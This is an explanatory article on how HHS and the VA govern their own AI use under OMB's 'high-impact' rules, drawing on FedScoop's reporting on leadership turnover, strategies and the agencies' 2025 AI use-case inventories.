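# FedScoop's Coverage of AI Governance at HHS and the Department of Veterans Affairs

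## FedScoop, the two departments and the rules they must follow

FedScoop is an American trade news site that covers technology in the federal government. It regularly reports on how agencies govern their own use of artificial intelligence, including which systems they run, who is responsible for them, and what checks officials make before relying on the results. Its coverage includes the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) and the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), where AI affects medical care and public benefits.

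### The publication and its business

Scoop News Group publishes FedScoop alongside sister sites on defense, cybersecurity, state government and education, and describes its business as "world-class news and events". Goldy Kamali founded the company and is its chief executive. According to *FedScoop*, a profile by the news-rating site Media Bias/Fact Check, the company does not publicly disclose who owns it, though a Washington Post article indicates that Kamali does.

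FedScoop writes for the officials who buy and run government technology and for the companies that sell it to them. On its contact page, it claims more than 7.1 million "monthly unique engagements." The federal technology market is worth more than $100 billion, according to a job notice shared with business journalists in *FedScoop seeks a tech and government reporter* (Roush, 2025). FedScoop covers companies competing for that money, and some of them also pay for its advertising, podcasts and awards.

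FedScoop has a standing statement that distinguishes its news from paid material. A subsidiary called SNG Content Studio makes the sponsored content in consultation with the clients who pay for it. FedScoop's editorial staff do not produce this content, but it must meet the site's editorial and design standards. One episode of the Daily Scoop Podcast followed a news item about discounted SAP software for agencies with an interview with a vice president of Databricks, a data company. FedScoop labelled the interview as sponsored by Databricks. Such labels can be missing when the material is promoted elsewhere. GDIT's *AI’s rising tide*, on the large government contractor's "GDIT In The News" page, promotes "a new FedScoop video interview" on AI in government health care. Readers cannot tell from that description alone whether the newsroom or the studio made the video.

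The awards also make it harder to separate FedScoop's sponsors from its editorial work. Amazon Web Services, Databricks, Salesforce and SAP sponsored the 2025 FedScoop 50, an annual list of federal technology leaders. Nine company executives won in the industry category, and three of them worked for sponsors. The same list from FedScoop (2025) honored HHS's chief data officer and the chief information officer of its Medicare and Medicaid agency. The public cast more than 1.2 million votes, and there is no sign that sponsorship won anyone a prize. Still, on the page for the following year's awards, FedScoop (2026) invites companies to sponsor the FedScoop 50 "and other editorial programs", which seems inconsistent with the publisher's separation of sponsors and editorial staff.

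An award citation is therefore poor evidence of how well an official governs AI. FedScoop's news reporting should be judged separately, and the agencies do not always welcome it. In early 2026, its analysis *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact’* questioned the department's risk labels at length after HHS did not answer several requests for comment.

Madison Alder and K. Sophie Will are the reporters who matter most here. Alder, formerly of Bloomberg Law, has tracked government uses of AI, according to FedScoop's author page. She also interviewed the official who took over HHS's technology and AI duties in an earlier reorganization. *HHS's tech reorganization*, from HHS's health technology office (ONC), summarizes that interview. Will was previously an investigative data reporter at Bloomberg Industry Group, and her FedScoop page lists her 2026 story on the resignation of VA's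 health chief. Managing editor Matt Bracken also covers the beat and wrote FedScoop's story about the departure of VA's top AI official.

### What the two departments do

HHS pays for, regulates and studies much of American health care. Its Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) supports coverage for more than 160 million people. Other divisions approve drugs (FDA), track disease (CDC), fund medical research (NIH) and run programs for children and families (ACF). VA treats veterans in the hospitals and clinics of its Veterans Health Administration (VHA) and decides their claims for disability pay and other benefits.

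Errors in either department can directly affect people. VA clinicians use AI to help find lung nodules on cancer screening exams, which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) cites as a success. If both the software and the doctor miss a nodule, the patient may be diagnosed late. VA also uses statistical models to sort patients by risk, and a score that is too low could leave a sick person without extra attention. A false fraud alert or a misread document could delay someone's benefits payment. Even problems with conventional software can put many people at risk. Federal News Network reported a VA watchdog's warning that hundreds of thousands of veterans treated at sites using one electronic record system were at risk of receiving the wrong medication.

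### From inventories to "high-impact"

The duty to list AI uses dates from the last weeks of Donald Trump's first term. The White House's *Promoting the Use of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Government* (2020), better known as Executive Order 13960, required each agency to prepare an annual inventory of its current and planned AI uses and publish it as far as the law allowed. Officials also had to check those uses against nine principles, such as accuracy and transparency, and either fix or retire any that fell short. The order did not cover national security systems, research, or AI inside common products such as word processors, and it had no separate category for riskier uses. Congress wrote the inventory requirement into law in 2022.

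The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets the rules for agencies' use of AI, created the two categories in March 2024. They appeared in a Biden-era memo, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), usually called M-24-10. According to Friedler and Selbst's *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (2025), "rights-impacting" AI significantly affected civil rights, privacy, equal opportunities or access to services, while "safety-impacting" AI significantly affected human life, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets. Agencies had until December 1, 2024 to put safeguards around both kinds or stop using them, and had to label both in that year's inventories.

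In April 2025 the second Trump administration replaced that memo with M-25-21, OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), which merges the two labels into one, "high-impact". Friedler and Selbst find that the new memo gives less weight to bias and equity, and removes voting infrastructure and a range of education uses from the list of presumed risks. They find that most of the rest is unchanged, including the rule that an agency must meet the minimum safeguards or stop using the system. Friedler contributed to the Biden memo, so she has some stake in its survival, but the texts of the two memos support the comparison.

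Both memos rely on the chief AI officer, the official responsible for an agency's AI strategy, inventory and risk management. At least 57 agencies had appointed one by July 2024, according to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*. Under M-25-21, the officer promotes AI across the agency but also oversees compliance, tracks high-impact uses centrally, sets up independent review and decides on waivers. Promotion and oversight can conflict. A White House fact sheet, quoted by MeriTalk, signalled a preference for promotion by recasting the officers as "change agents and AI advocates". The officer can also hold another post. VA's chief AI officer was also its chief technology officer in September 2025, according to a witness list from the U.S. House of Representatives (2025), and HHS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Strategy* names its chief information officer as acting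 chief AI officer.

### How the high-impact test works

OMB defines high-impact AI as "AI with an output that serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions" whose effect is legal, material, binding or significant. That effect has to fall on at least one of six things:

- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment or other programs
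- access to critical government resources or services
- human health and safety
- critical infrastructure or public safety
- strategic assets or resources, including sensitive or classified information

A high-impact finding depends on two conditions, one about how much the decision relies on the AI output and the other about how the decision affects people or assets. OMB allows such a finding with or without human oversight. But its list of definitions does not include "principal basis", which leaves agencies considerable discretion in interpreting the term.

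To limit the room for interpretation, OMB lists fifteen categories of use that it presumes to be high-impact. The health care category includes the medical functions of devices, patient diagnosis, risk assessment and treatment, and the allocation of care under public insurance. A separate category covers applications for critical federal benefits, decisions on continued eligibility, and fraud detection. The presumption still depends on whether the AI serves as a "principal basis" for an agency decision or action.

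An agency can conclude that a use in one of these categories is not high-impact. The responsible official must put the reasons in writing and notify the chief AI officer, who must give OMB the determination on request and may reopen it at any time. The agency must also publish a summary with its justification, as far as law and policy permit. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told FedScoop that HHS, which labelled only two uses high-impact, appeared to be using "principal basis" as a workaround, with two-sentence justifications. Outsiders can't easily check this claim, because OMB never specified how much a decision must rely on an AI output, and two sentences rarely describe how staff use a tool in practice.

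If the label stays, the agency owes seven minimum practices:

1. It tests the AI before deployment, under conditions that reflect expected real use, and plans for the risks. Where a vendor keeps the model closed, staff can query it and study the answers.
2. It completes an impact assessment covering purpose, data, costs and effects on rights. A reviewer inside the agency who had no part in development comments on it, and a named person signs to accept the risk.
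3. It monitors the system after launch for failures, changes and harm.
4. It trains the people who operate the AI, repeatedly and on that specific system.
5. It provides suitable human oversight and, when practicable, a fail-safe.
6. It gives affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate.
7. It takes feedback from users and the public, where appropriate.

Because the last three items are qualified, an agency could satisfy them with minimal effort. But agencies had until April 3, 2026 to document the practices, and they had to stop any high-impact use that did not comply. HHS promised in its *Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (2025) that its divisions would shut off any tool that missed the deadline until it complied.

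A waiver excuses a use from one or more of the practices but, unlike a determination that the use is not high-impact, leaves its high-impact label in place. To grant one, the chief AI officer must find in writing, from a risk assessment of that particular system, that compliance would raise overall risks to safety or rights, or would create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer cannot delegate the decision and must renew it every year. Under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), agencies report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary. Small, short pilots are separately exempt if the chief AI officer certifies them, people can opt out when possible, and staff follow the practices where practicable.

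### A clinical-note tool, taken through the test

An ambient scribe is software that listens to a medical visit and drafts the clinical note for the clinician to check. If a federal clinic buys one, M-25-21 covers it, because the memo applies to AI that agencies acquire as well as AI they build, and its definition of AI includes generative AI.

The tool's output is a draft note. An agency could argue that the draft isn't a principal basis for any decision, because the doctor decides on treatment from the examination and uses the note only to record it. That argument is plausible while the doctor still remembers the visit, but it is weaker a month later, when a different doctor adjusts a prescription after reading a note in which the software omitted an allergy. The first doctor's signature doesn't take the tool outside the definition of high-impact AI. The case for calling it high-impact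 is much stronger if the product also suggests diagnoses or orders.

Whether the scribe is presumed high-impact depends on the same facts. OMB's list of presumed categories includes treatment and diagnosis but not note-taking itself. Drafting documents is on a separate list of everyday commercial uses that agencies may report collectively, but any high-impact use needs its own entry. The clinic therefore has to decide whether the scribe is high-impact before it can treat it as office software. If it decides that the scribe falls in a presumed category but doesn't meet the definition of high-impact, it documents why and notifies the chief AI officer, and the agency publishes a summary.

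If the scribe is instead high-impact, staff might test it on simulated visits before launch and count the omissions and invented symptoms. The impact assessment would compare the time saved with the harm a wrong note could do, and someone outside the project would review it. After launch, the clinic would keep sampling notes, especially when the vendor changes the model, and train clinicians to check drafts against what they heard. Patients would need a way to have errors corrected, perhaps through the existing process for amending medical records. The agency also has to answer questions in its inventory about testing, monitoring, training and appeals once the scribe is fully deployed, but not during a pilot.

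A waiver would be hard to justify on grounds of convenience. If the clinic skipped testing because the vendor was in a hurry, neither of OMB's two reasons for a waiver would apply. Clinicians would have to go back to writing the notes themselves until the clinic had tested the tool.

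## What official plans and appointments show

Each department must decide which AI uses are high-impact, who tests them and whether to grant waivers. HHS and VA describe how they intend to do this in published strategies and compliance plans, and they post the names of the responsible officials online. The officials listed at HHS have changed often, and FedScoop has repeatedly reported the changes by comparing versions of a webpage.

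### Three HHS plans

HHS has issued three department-wide AI plans, each under a different administration. Its seven-page January 2021 strategy proposed an AI Council to coordinate the work. HHS's *Strategic Plan for the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Health, Human Services* (2025) was more than 190 pages long. HHS issued the 20-page "OneHHS" strategy on September 30, 2025, and announced it on December 4.

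Most of the difference in length comes from subject matter. The January 2025 plan covers the whole health and human services sector, from drug development to public health, and only its seven-page last chapter deals with HHS's own operations. The governance section in that chapter is about a page long, and the OneHHS strategy covers governance in a little more than a page.

The aims overlap too. In January 2025 HHS wanted to encourage innovation, promote trustworthy AI, widen access to technology and train its workforce. The OneHHS strategy has five pillars:

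1. governance and risk management
2. shared infrastructure and platforms
3. workforce training and less paperwork
4. reproducible health research
5. modernized care and public health

The clearest change is in how HHS discusses harm. The January 2025 plan warns that inaccurate AI can injure people or deny them access to services, and that biased systems can misclassify what people need. It cites research on racial bias in a health care algorithm. The OneHHS strategy has no comparable discussion, although it says HHS's AI contracts will include civil rights protections. In his introductory letter, Jim O'Neill, then deputy secretary, complained about red tape, and the strategy encourages a "try-first" culture among staff.

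In the January 2025 plan, HHS wrote that its optimism about AI "is tempered with a deep sense of responsibility." It used the same words eight months later, under a new administration, in its compliance plan for M-25-21. Since two administrations with different priorities both used this wording, it isn't much of a guide to what either will do.

The newer documents are more useful where they assign duties. HHS set up an AI Governance Board, led by O'Neill and made up of leaders from its divisions, to oversee all major AI decisions. The board has to meet only twice a year, which is not much for a department with hundreds of AI uses. However, members can confer more often, and a separate group of senior leaders handles deployment and training. HHS also says it will measure the share of high-impact uses that have completed impact assessments and independent reviews. That would be a good measure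 of compliance, but HHS lists it as an example and sets no target or reporting date.

HHS planned to develop its waiver procedure throughout fiscal year 2026, which ended on September 30, 2026, almost six months after the deadline for the minimum risk practices. Officials may therefore have had to rule on waivers before they had finished writing the procedure. HHS also published inconsistent forecasts on the same day. In its strategy, it expected its AI uses to grow by about 70% in a year, but in its compliance plan, it expected them to nearly double.

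### Who has run AI at HHS

Since 2021, six people have held the post of chief AI officer at HHS, permanently or as acting chief, and a seventh reportedly did.

- Oki Mek was the first. He left on February 26, 2022 after a year in the role, according to Becker's Hospital Review, which credited FedScoop with the news.
- Greg Singleton replaced him in March 2022, and HHS still listed him as chief AI officer in mid-May 2024.
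- Micky Tripathi, the national coordinator for health IT, became acting chief by late May 2024. A spokesperson noted that OMB now required an executive-level official, as Alder, in *HHS names acting chief AI officer as it searches for permanent official*, reported. Singleton stayed on in the department's IT workforce.
- Meghan Dierks took the permanent post after Tripathi's 2024 reorganization. MeriTalk found her biography on the department's website alongside those of a new chief technology officer and a new chief data officer.
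- Peter Bowman-Davis is the uncertain case. In spring 2025 Politico reported that HHS had chosen him, and Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS taps AI chief* added that he was on leave from Yale, where he had enrolled after finishing high school in 2021. HHS listed him as a senior advisor in the secretary's office and declined to comment on personnel.
- Clark Minor, a former Palantir executive and the department's chief information officer, was acting chief AI officer by September 30, 2025, when he issued the strategy and the compliance plan. HHS also gave him both titles on its website.
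- David Hong, the acting chief information officer, now holds the AI post, also in an acting capacity.

Hong's position was unclear at first. FedScoop's *Clark Minor out as Health and Human Services’ IT chief* reported that HHS had replaced Minor with Hong in the top IT post on its leadership page. In a copy of the page from July 28, 2026, kept by FedScoop, HHS (2026) listed Hong as acting chief information officer and Arman Sharma as deputy chief AI officer. The page listed the chief technology officer's post as vacant and did not list a chief AI officer.

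By October 19, GovCIO Media & Research's *Who's in Charge of AI and SI at Top Federal Agencies* listed Hong as acting "chief super intelligence officer", citing the department's leadership page. The title follows a September 2026 executive order telling agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". *State Department orders 'super intelligence' wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026) reported that an internal cable at that department also applied the change to official titles. Hong's post is therefore the chief artificial intelligence officer post under a new name. It isn't clear when he took it on, or whether anyone held it in late July. GovCIO Media & Research lists Minor as a special advisor to the chief information officer's office, so he had not left HHS entirely.

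### The AI office moves out and back

HHS has moved its AI office as well as changed its leaders. In 2024 it put its technology, data and AI chiefs in a new office under Tripathi, who until then had worked mainly on national health IT policy. In FedScoop's *Staffing, AI policy top of mind for HHS's new technology-focused assistant secretary*, he said that filling the three posts was "job one", followed by complying with OMB's AI memo and writing internal policies. He worried that employees unsure of the rules would avoid AI for fear of breaking them.

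HHS reversed the move in March 2026. According to Federal News Network's *HHS CIO regains authority in latest reorganization* (2026), the three chiefs moved back under the chief information officer, and the health IT coordinator went back to working only on nationwide health IT. HHS argued that a single team could provide shared cloud, security, data and AI services to every division. Minor said it would also let the department "move faster on shared platforms".

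Either arrangement is reasonable. A health policy office may be better placed to judge how an AI tool affects patients, while a chief information officer controls the systems and security approvals the tool needs before anyone can use it. The AI post had already moved back in practice before HHS announced the change. Minor held both jobs by September 2025, and his office's leadership page listed a deputy AI chief in February 2026.

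Alder covered that February page in another FedScoop story, *HHS reports changes in deputy IT, artificial intelligence leadership*. She noticed that Kevin Duvall, who had been both deputy chief information officer and acting deputy AI chief, was gone. Hong and Sharma had replaced him. She counted acting officials in seven of the ten roles on the page, whereas Nextgov/FCW counted six of eight officials in *HHS IT leadership experiences additional shakeup* (2026). Both counts are right. They differ because one of the six, the acting information security chief, held two acting roles, as the names in *Majority of HHS’ Office of the CIO Officials Now Serving in Acting* (Collins, 2026) show.

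FedScoop's accounts of these changes are largely consistent with the department's own pages. But comparing webpages shows only that a name changed and roughly when. Alder wrote that it was unclear why Duvall had left or when his successors had started, and HHS did not respond to her questions.

### Counting AI users at CMS

For months, HHS's Medicare and Medicaid agency had advertised that roughly 80% of its staff used AI, including its own chatbot, CMS Chat. In September 2026, its chief information officer, Patrick Newbold, questioned whether that number mattered. He said at a conference that the agency was now "leading with outcomes" (Alder, 2026, *Top CMS tech official says agency is shifting focus from AI usage*). He still considered usage worth tracking, but no longer the main focus.

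Newbold's doubt is well founded. A count of users doesn't distinguish an employee who asks a chatbot to shorten an email from one who relies on it to interpret a payment rule, and it doesn't measure whether either got a correct answer. His doubt also applies to his own department's strategy, in which HHS proposes to judge its workforce program partly by the number of active users.

Newbold's alternative is less developed. CMS tracks technology goals in a forum called Tech Pulse, which started about 20 months before he spoke and follows a model from the Social Security Administration. As an example, he told FedScoop about a plan to run the agency's systems on several cloud providers by the end of the fiscal year. That is an IT outcome and doesn't show whether Medicare patients are better off. Cost may be another reason for CMS to look beyond usage. Newbold said the discounted AI deals negotiated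 for federal agencies would not last forever, and that CMS needed to control use to keep its costs from starting to "spiral".

### VA's plans and review bodies

VA's AI leadership has been steadier. After an October 2023 executive order required agencies to appoint a chief AI officer, VA added the role to the duties of its chief technology officer, Charles Worthington, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *VA Taps CTO Charles Worthington With Dual AI Chief Role*. He used both titles in his February 2024 testimony to Congress, *Artificial Intelligence at VA* (Worthington, 2024), and kept them for the next two years.

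Emails that the Department of Veterans Affairs (2025) released with redactions, and that the American Civil Liberties Union put online, show how Worthington read M-25-21 in private. On April 4, 2025, the day OMB circulated the memo to agencies, he told colleagues that it kept many of the old requirements in slimmer form and that VA should "keep doing what we're doing, but go faster". His reading agrees with Friedler and Selbst's comparison of the two memos. On April 10 he welcomed the emphasis on "action and results, not studies and analysis", and on April 22 he wrote that VA should seize AI opportunities aggressively while applying "common sense safeguards" in sensitive areas such as health care and benefit decisions.

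Worthington saw M-25-21 as a reason to speed up, but he still treated the safeguards as mandatory. The emails also show practical limits on his authority. He needed approval to send his summary of the memo to VA's AI leaders. He asked for it on April 10 and was still asking on April 22. In another message, he wrote that VA had "very few AI experts" and asked to keep one who could not yet get a desk near her home.

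The same emails show how OMB chose a VA success story for a White House fact sheet. OMB first wanted to feature VA's wound-measurement software, but VA's deputy AI chief, Kimberly McManus, said her team was more excited about two other tools, one for predicting opioid risk and one for finding lung nodules. OMB chose the lung tool. Agencies naturally offer the uses they are proudest of, so a fact sheet like this can't show how their other systems perform.

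VA published its full strategy that October, and FedScoop keeps a copy printed on October 8. The Department of Veterans Affairs' *Building the Future* sets five priorities:

1. give employees useful and affordable AI tools
2. redesign major workflows around AI and automation
3. invest in data and infrastructure
4. train the workforce and hire experts
5. earn veterans' trust through open and effective governance

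The title uses "high-impact" mostly to mean AI that produces large benefits, which can confuse readers who know OMB's use of the term. The fifth priority uses OMB's meaning and commits VA to bringing 100% of its high-impact uses up to the new risk standards. That could be difficult for many of them. VA wants software that recommends treatments as well as transcribes visits, and automation that makes preliminary decisions on benefit claims. Both are close to the kinds of use that M-25-21 presumes to be high-impact.

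VA's strategy is easier to check than HHS's because more of its goals have numbers. VA wants at least 10 experts in an "AI Corps" for a workforce of more than 400,000, and 10 more AI uses running on its data platforms in fiscal year 2026. Its evidence of success is limited. The time savings for VA GPT, the chat tool it built for staff, come from users' own estimates. To show that veterans trust ambient scribes, VA cites research in which 71% of 75 veterans had no fears about the technology, but this doesn't measure the scribes' accuracy.

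In 2023, FedScoop reported that VA used checklists for trustworthy AI and had a review board and an oversight committee. Two years later, VA's strategy described the department's AI governance as "nascent but growing". The strategy doesn't mention the checklists or the oversight committee. It does mention an executive group that coordinates AI work, and it describes plans for governance bodies in VHA's regional networks to manage high-impact health care uses.

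VA also planned to formalize cooperation through "an AI governance council or similar mechanism", but Worthington had already addressed his April message to the members of an AI Governance Council. The council evidently existed in some form, though VA did not yet consider it formal, and VA's inspector general has also described coordination at the department as informal. A committee's name is therefore weak evidence of oversight unless VA also shows how often the committee meets and what it can stop.

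Worthington announced on March 12, 2026, that he was leaving. FedScoop's *Charles Worthington, top VA tech and AI official, departs agency* credited him with making VA one of the government's most prolific users of AI and repeated his claim that the chat tool saved staff more than two hours a week. The article did not discuss how well VA had managed risk under him, which was half of his job as chief AI officer.

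A VA spokesperson told MeriTalk (2026) that McManus had taken over as acting chief AI officer and that George Waddington had become acting chief technology officer. McManus was still acting chief AI officer on September 2, when MeriTalk reported her plans for new AI tools and staff training, and GovCIO Media & Research listed her in that role in October.

### Has turnover weakened HHS's controls?

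The leadership changes at HHS look badly timed because they came on either side of the April 3 deadline for the minimum risk practices. O'Neill, who led the governance board, announced his departure in February 2026, around the time Duvall disappeared from the leadership page. The FDA's technology and AI chief left in June, and Minor had lost the top IT job by late July.

Turnover in these posts could cause harm. Only the chief AI officer can sign a waiver, so if the post was empty in late July, a division that needed one would have had to comply fully or stop using the tool. A new board leader might also know too little about a system to question the people who built it.

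None of the reporting or documents connects a personnel change at HHS to a missed review, an improper waiver or a tool that ran without its safeguards. A missing name on a webpage doesn't prove that the post was vacant. HHS is also not unusual, since GovCIO Media & Research could not identify the AI chief at six other agencies, including the Justice Department and the Department of Homeland Security.

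VA's experience also casts doubt on a simple link between turnover and weak governance, because VA kept the same AI chief for about two years and still described its governance as nascent. HHS had some continuity below the top. Sharma was acting deputy AI chief by February 2026, before Minor lost his post, and by July he was leading the implementation of the AI strategy without "acting" in his title. HHS could help show whether turnover affected its governance by publishing when its governance board met and when officials signed the impact assessment for each high-impact use.

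## What the published lists of AI uses show

HHS and VA published their 2025 AI use case inventories in late January 2026. Each row of these spreadsheets describes one planned, current or recently retired use of AI, with columns for its purpose, its stage of development and whether the agency considers it high-impact. Schneier on Security's *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning* (2026) observed that most people who didn't read FedScoop regularly had probably missed the inventories.

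FedScoop published two analyses of HHS's list in early 2026, one about its growth and one about its risk labels. For both, FedScoop compared the entries with the previous year's list and with other agencies' lists, and asked outside researchers about the results. It also sent HHS questions through the department's press form and directly to spokespeople, including detailed questions about the high-impact test. HHS answered none of them, so FedScoop could report what HHS had written about its tools but not how officials had reached their decisions.

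### What HHS added

HHS listed 447 AI uses for 2025, up 65% from 271 in 2024, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). GovExec wrongly called all 447 "active". FedScoop's *HHS’s reported AI uses soar, including pilots to address staff ‘shortage’* reported that over half had not moved past the pilot stage.

Progress varies a lot between divisions. The Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, counted uses by stage at four of them. Fierce Healthcare's *AI use is surging across HHS* printed the results as percentages, but they are evidently counts, because NIH's figures add up to 124, the number of uses NIH reported. Read as counts, the figures show that FDA had deployed 42 of its 67 uses and CMS only 16 of its 73. The center also warned that new reporting requirements might account for some of the growth. That happened at NASA, whose list went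 from 18 uses to 425 mainly because it began including research projects, a spokeswoman explained in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. HHS has not explained its increase.

The "shortage" in FedScoop's headline refers to staffing at HHS's Office for Civil Rights. The office was piloting ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot, and gave "staffing shortages" as the problem it wanted to solve. Staff were using ChatGPT in investigations to put legal concepts into plain language and find patterns in court rulings about Medicaid. They were using Copilot to answer the public faster. HHS had moved to fire thousands of employees over the previous year, and Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told FedScoop that the shortage might be a problem "of their own making."

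Two entries from one office are weak evidence that the job cuts and the new tools are linked, though a link is plausible. Neither entry described how the tool would make up for missing staff. NIH lost more than 4,000 employees in about a year while its AI uses rose from 82 to 124, according to Federal News Network's *NIH expands AI pilots amid staffing reductions* (2026). But an NIH official attributed some of the expansion to new government-wide purchasing deals.

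HHS named Palantir, a data analysis company, as a vendor for more than 15 AI uses, most of them at the Administration for Children and Families (ACF). One searches job descriptions for conflicts with President Trump's orders against diversity, equity and inclusion programs, and another searches grants for the same conflicts. HHS had already deployed both and labelled neither as high-impact, although a flag from the grant search could contribute to an organization losing its grant.

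HHS's RealFood.gov website sends visitors with health questions to Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, but FedScoop found no entry for this use on the department's main list. HHS listed an xAI product only in its separate inventory of common commercial tools, for drafting documents and managing social media. The omission from the main list is at least debatable because OMB counts AI that agencies use to "provide the public with a particular benefit", though HHS could argue that the public, not the department, uses Grok on the site.

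### Missing codes and privacy assessments

HHS made its new list hard to compare with the old one by leaving out the code that identifies each use. Without the codes, a reader who finds an unfamiliar title can't tell whether the tool is new or renamed. FedScoop treated this as a shortcoming and in a later article called the codes required. OMB includes them in the data agencies submit, but its instructions let agencies delete them from the public version. HHS therefore seems to have followed the rules, and OMB would have to change the rules to fix the problem.

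FedScoop also found that only one entry gave the location of a privacy impact assessment (PIA), which the law requires for technology that collects personal information. In the other entries, HHS gave no link or wrote that the assessment was forthcoming or not public. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union said this "defies the entire point of having a PIA".

Only one of the 447 entries links to an assessment, but FedScoop didn't report how many of the uses involve personal information, and those that don't may not need one. A missing link also doesn't prove that HHS skipped the assessment, since OMB asks for a link only when the assessment is public. Even full compliance with OMB's guidance might not be enough to protect privacy. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, found that the guidance did not fully address eight of ten privacy challenges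 that experts had identified (GAO, 2026).

Despite these gaps, Wirtschafter considered HHS's list one of the more detailed that agencies published for 2025.

### Two high-impact uses out of 447

FedScoop reported in its second analysis that HHS labelled just two uses, or 0.4% of its list, as high-impact. Both check people's identities. ACF plans to use image recognition to confirm that an adult applying to sponsor an unaccompanied child is the same person throughout the vetting process. CMS's tool, iVeri-Fi, makes an "adjudication decision" that HHS did not explain.

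HHS listed both tools as pre-deployment but also wrote that a contractor had begun using iVeri-Fi in 2024, inside a system that supports eligibility workers. The inventory's questions about safeguards apply only to fully deployed high-impact uses, so HHS didn't have to answer them for any of its tools.

HHS put a risk label on only four uses in 2024, and none of them is high-impact on the 2025 list, which is unusual. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) matched more than 1,000 uses across the two years and found that 85% of those with a risk label in 2024 were high-impact in 2025.

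Two of the four belong to the Health Resources and Services Administration, which supports health care in underserved areas. It plans to have AI do "the first cut at scoring" scholarship essays and review documents on which sites may employ program members. HHS didn't record either as presumed high-impact, possibly because M-25-21 dropped a range of education uses from its list of uses presumed to be high-impact. But the memo's definition of high-impact still covers access to education, and a low first score could keep an applicant from getting a scholarship.

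### The refugee office's tools

The other two uses were at ACF's Office of Refugee Resettlement, which cares for unaccompanied children. Under a settlement in the lawsuit Ms. L. v. ICE, Customs and Border Protection must send the office certain facts about the adult when a child is separated from a parent or guardian at the border. The facts arrive as free text and are sometimes incomplete. The office used to track them by hand and inconsistently.

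Palantir's tool extracts the facts, puts them into searchable fields and identifies any that are missing, so that staff can ask for them sooner. HHS labelled the tool safety-impacting in 2024. In 2025 HHS recorded it as presumed high-impact but determined not to be, reasoning that it only extracts data from scanned notices and that its output is not "a principal basis" for decisions with a significant effect.

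HHS's description of the tool hardly changed between the two years. In HHS's 2024 entry, *Structuring and Validating Completeness of Case Data Information*, the AI did the first reading and the office's intake staff did the final review. That supports HHS's reasoning, because staff who check the fields against the original notice can correct mistakes. But if the AI miscopies a parent's name or treats a missing detail as present, a busy employee may have no reason to look again, and finding the child's family could take longer. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) told FedScoop that the margin for error in such work was "extremely low".

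The office's other tool appears to have changed more. It processes "notices of concern", which are forms about the safety of children who have left the office's care. Hundreds arrive each day, and HHS cited a shortage of staff to review them. In HHS's 2024 entry, *Triaging Notice of Concern Submissions*, the AI was going to recommend which notices staff should read first. The 2025 entry has a different title and mentions only extracting data and checking that forms are complete. If HHS dropped the ranking, it had a better case for dropping the label, since a bad ranking could leave an urgent notice unread. Without an identifying code, FedScoop could not be sure that both entries describe the same tool.

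### Is "principal basis" a loophole?

Anex-Ries suspected that HHS was using the phrase as a workaround. Venzke objected that agencies don't publish their full analysis when they use an exception, so outsiders can't double-check it. Wirtschafter was surprised to see so few high-impact uses at a health department, because OMB had in effect created "a category in high-impact built for them". She also called the "principal basis" test "extremely narrow".

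Sorelle Friedler, the computer scientist who contributed to the Biden-era rules, thinks the test makes little technical sense. AI often informs a person within a larger process, so it is hard to tell whether its output is the principal basis for that person's decision. She thinks it would be easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all. However, that test could also cover trivial tools, such as the search function a caseworker uses to find a file.

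It is also unclear how much the test changed between the two years. According to Brookings, the 2024 rules covered AI that could "control or significantly influence" outcomes, which is broader than AI that serves as the principal basis for them. FedScoop considered the old and new definitions relatively similar. If Brookings is right, HHS may have removed some labels because the rule had narrowed, although most other labelled uses across government kept their labels.

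None of the critics showed that HHS had mislabelled a particular tool. FedScoop wrote that it was unclear from the published information whether HHS was misclassifying uses. It also noted that NASA had labelled just one of its 425 uses high-impact.

HHS doesn't seem to have used the formal exception unusually often. Across the government, agencies recorded 110 uses as presumed high-impact but determined not to be. HHS accounted for 13 of these, or 12%, and it also has about 12% of all the uses agencies listed. HHS's other 432 entries are harder to assess. HHS apparently decided that these didn't fall into a presumed category in the first place, so it didn't have to publish any reasons.

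### What VA listed

VA's 2025 inventory has 367 entries, up from 229 in 2024. MeriTalk reported that VA had deployed 138 of the 367, was piloting 21, had 136 in pre-deployment and had retired 72. The 138 deployed uses were only eight more than the 130 in operation in 2024, a figure reported in Nextgov/FCW's *VA's latest AI inventory includes new suicide, EHR-focused use cases*. *VA inventory report reveals 367 AI systems operating in healthcare* (Oliverio, 2026) described all 367 as operating, but VA had retired or not yet launched more than half of them.

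Several entries concern suicide. Since 2017 VA has used a statistical model called REACH VET to find the 0.1% of veterans at highest risk, so that staff can contact them. VA recently added risk factors to the model, including military sexual trauma. It also plans to analyze the sound and wording of calls to its crisis line for signs of imminent danger. Officials told Nextgov/FCW that VA's AI in this area only supports clinicians' outreach and the training of crisis line staff. Another tool, STORM, estimates patients' risk of overdose or suicide. VA associates its use with a 22% decrease in mortality, though that association doesn't show how much of the decrease the tool caused.

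Most of VA's entries on health records are for planned uses. The office installing VA's new electronic record system listed five uses, including an AI agent that would help clinicians with documentation during visits. The office also retired MARS, a tool meant to find possible patient safety problems among technical support tickets. VA had expected those tickets to increase as more hospitals adopted the system, and it was about to resume installation at 13 sites.

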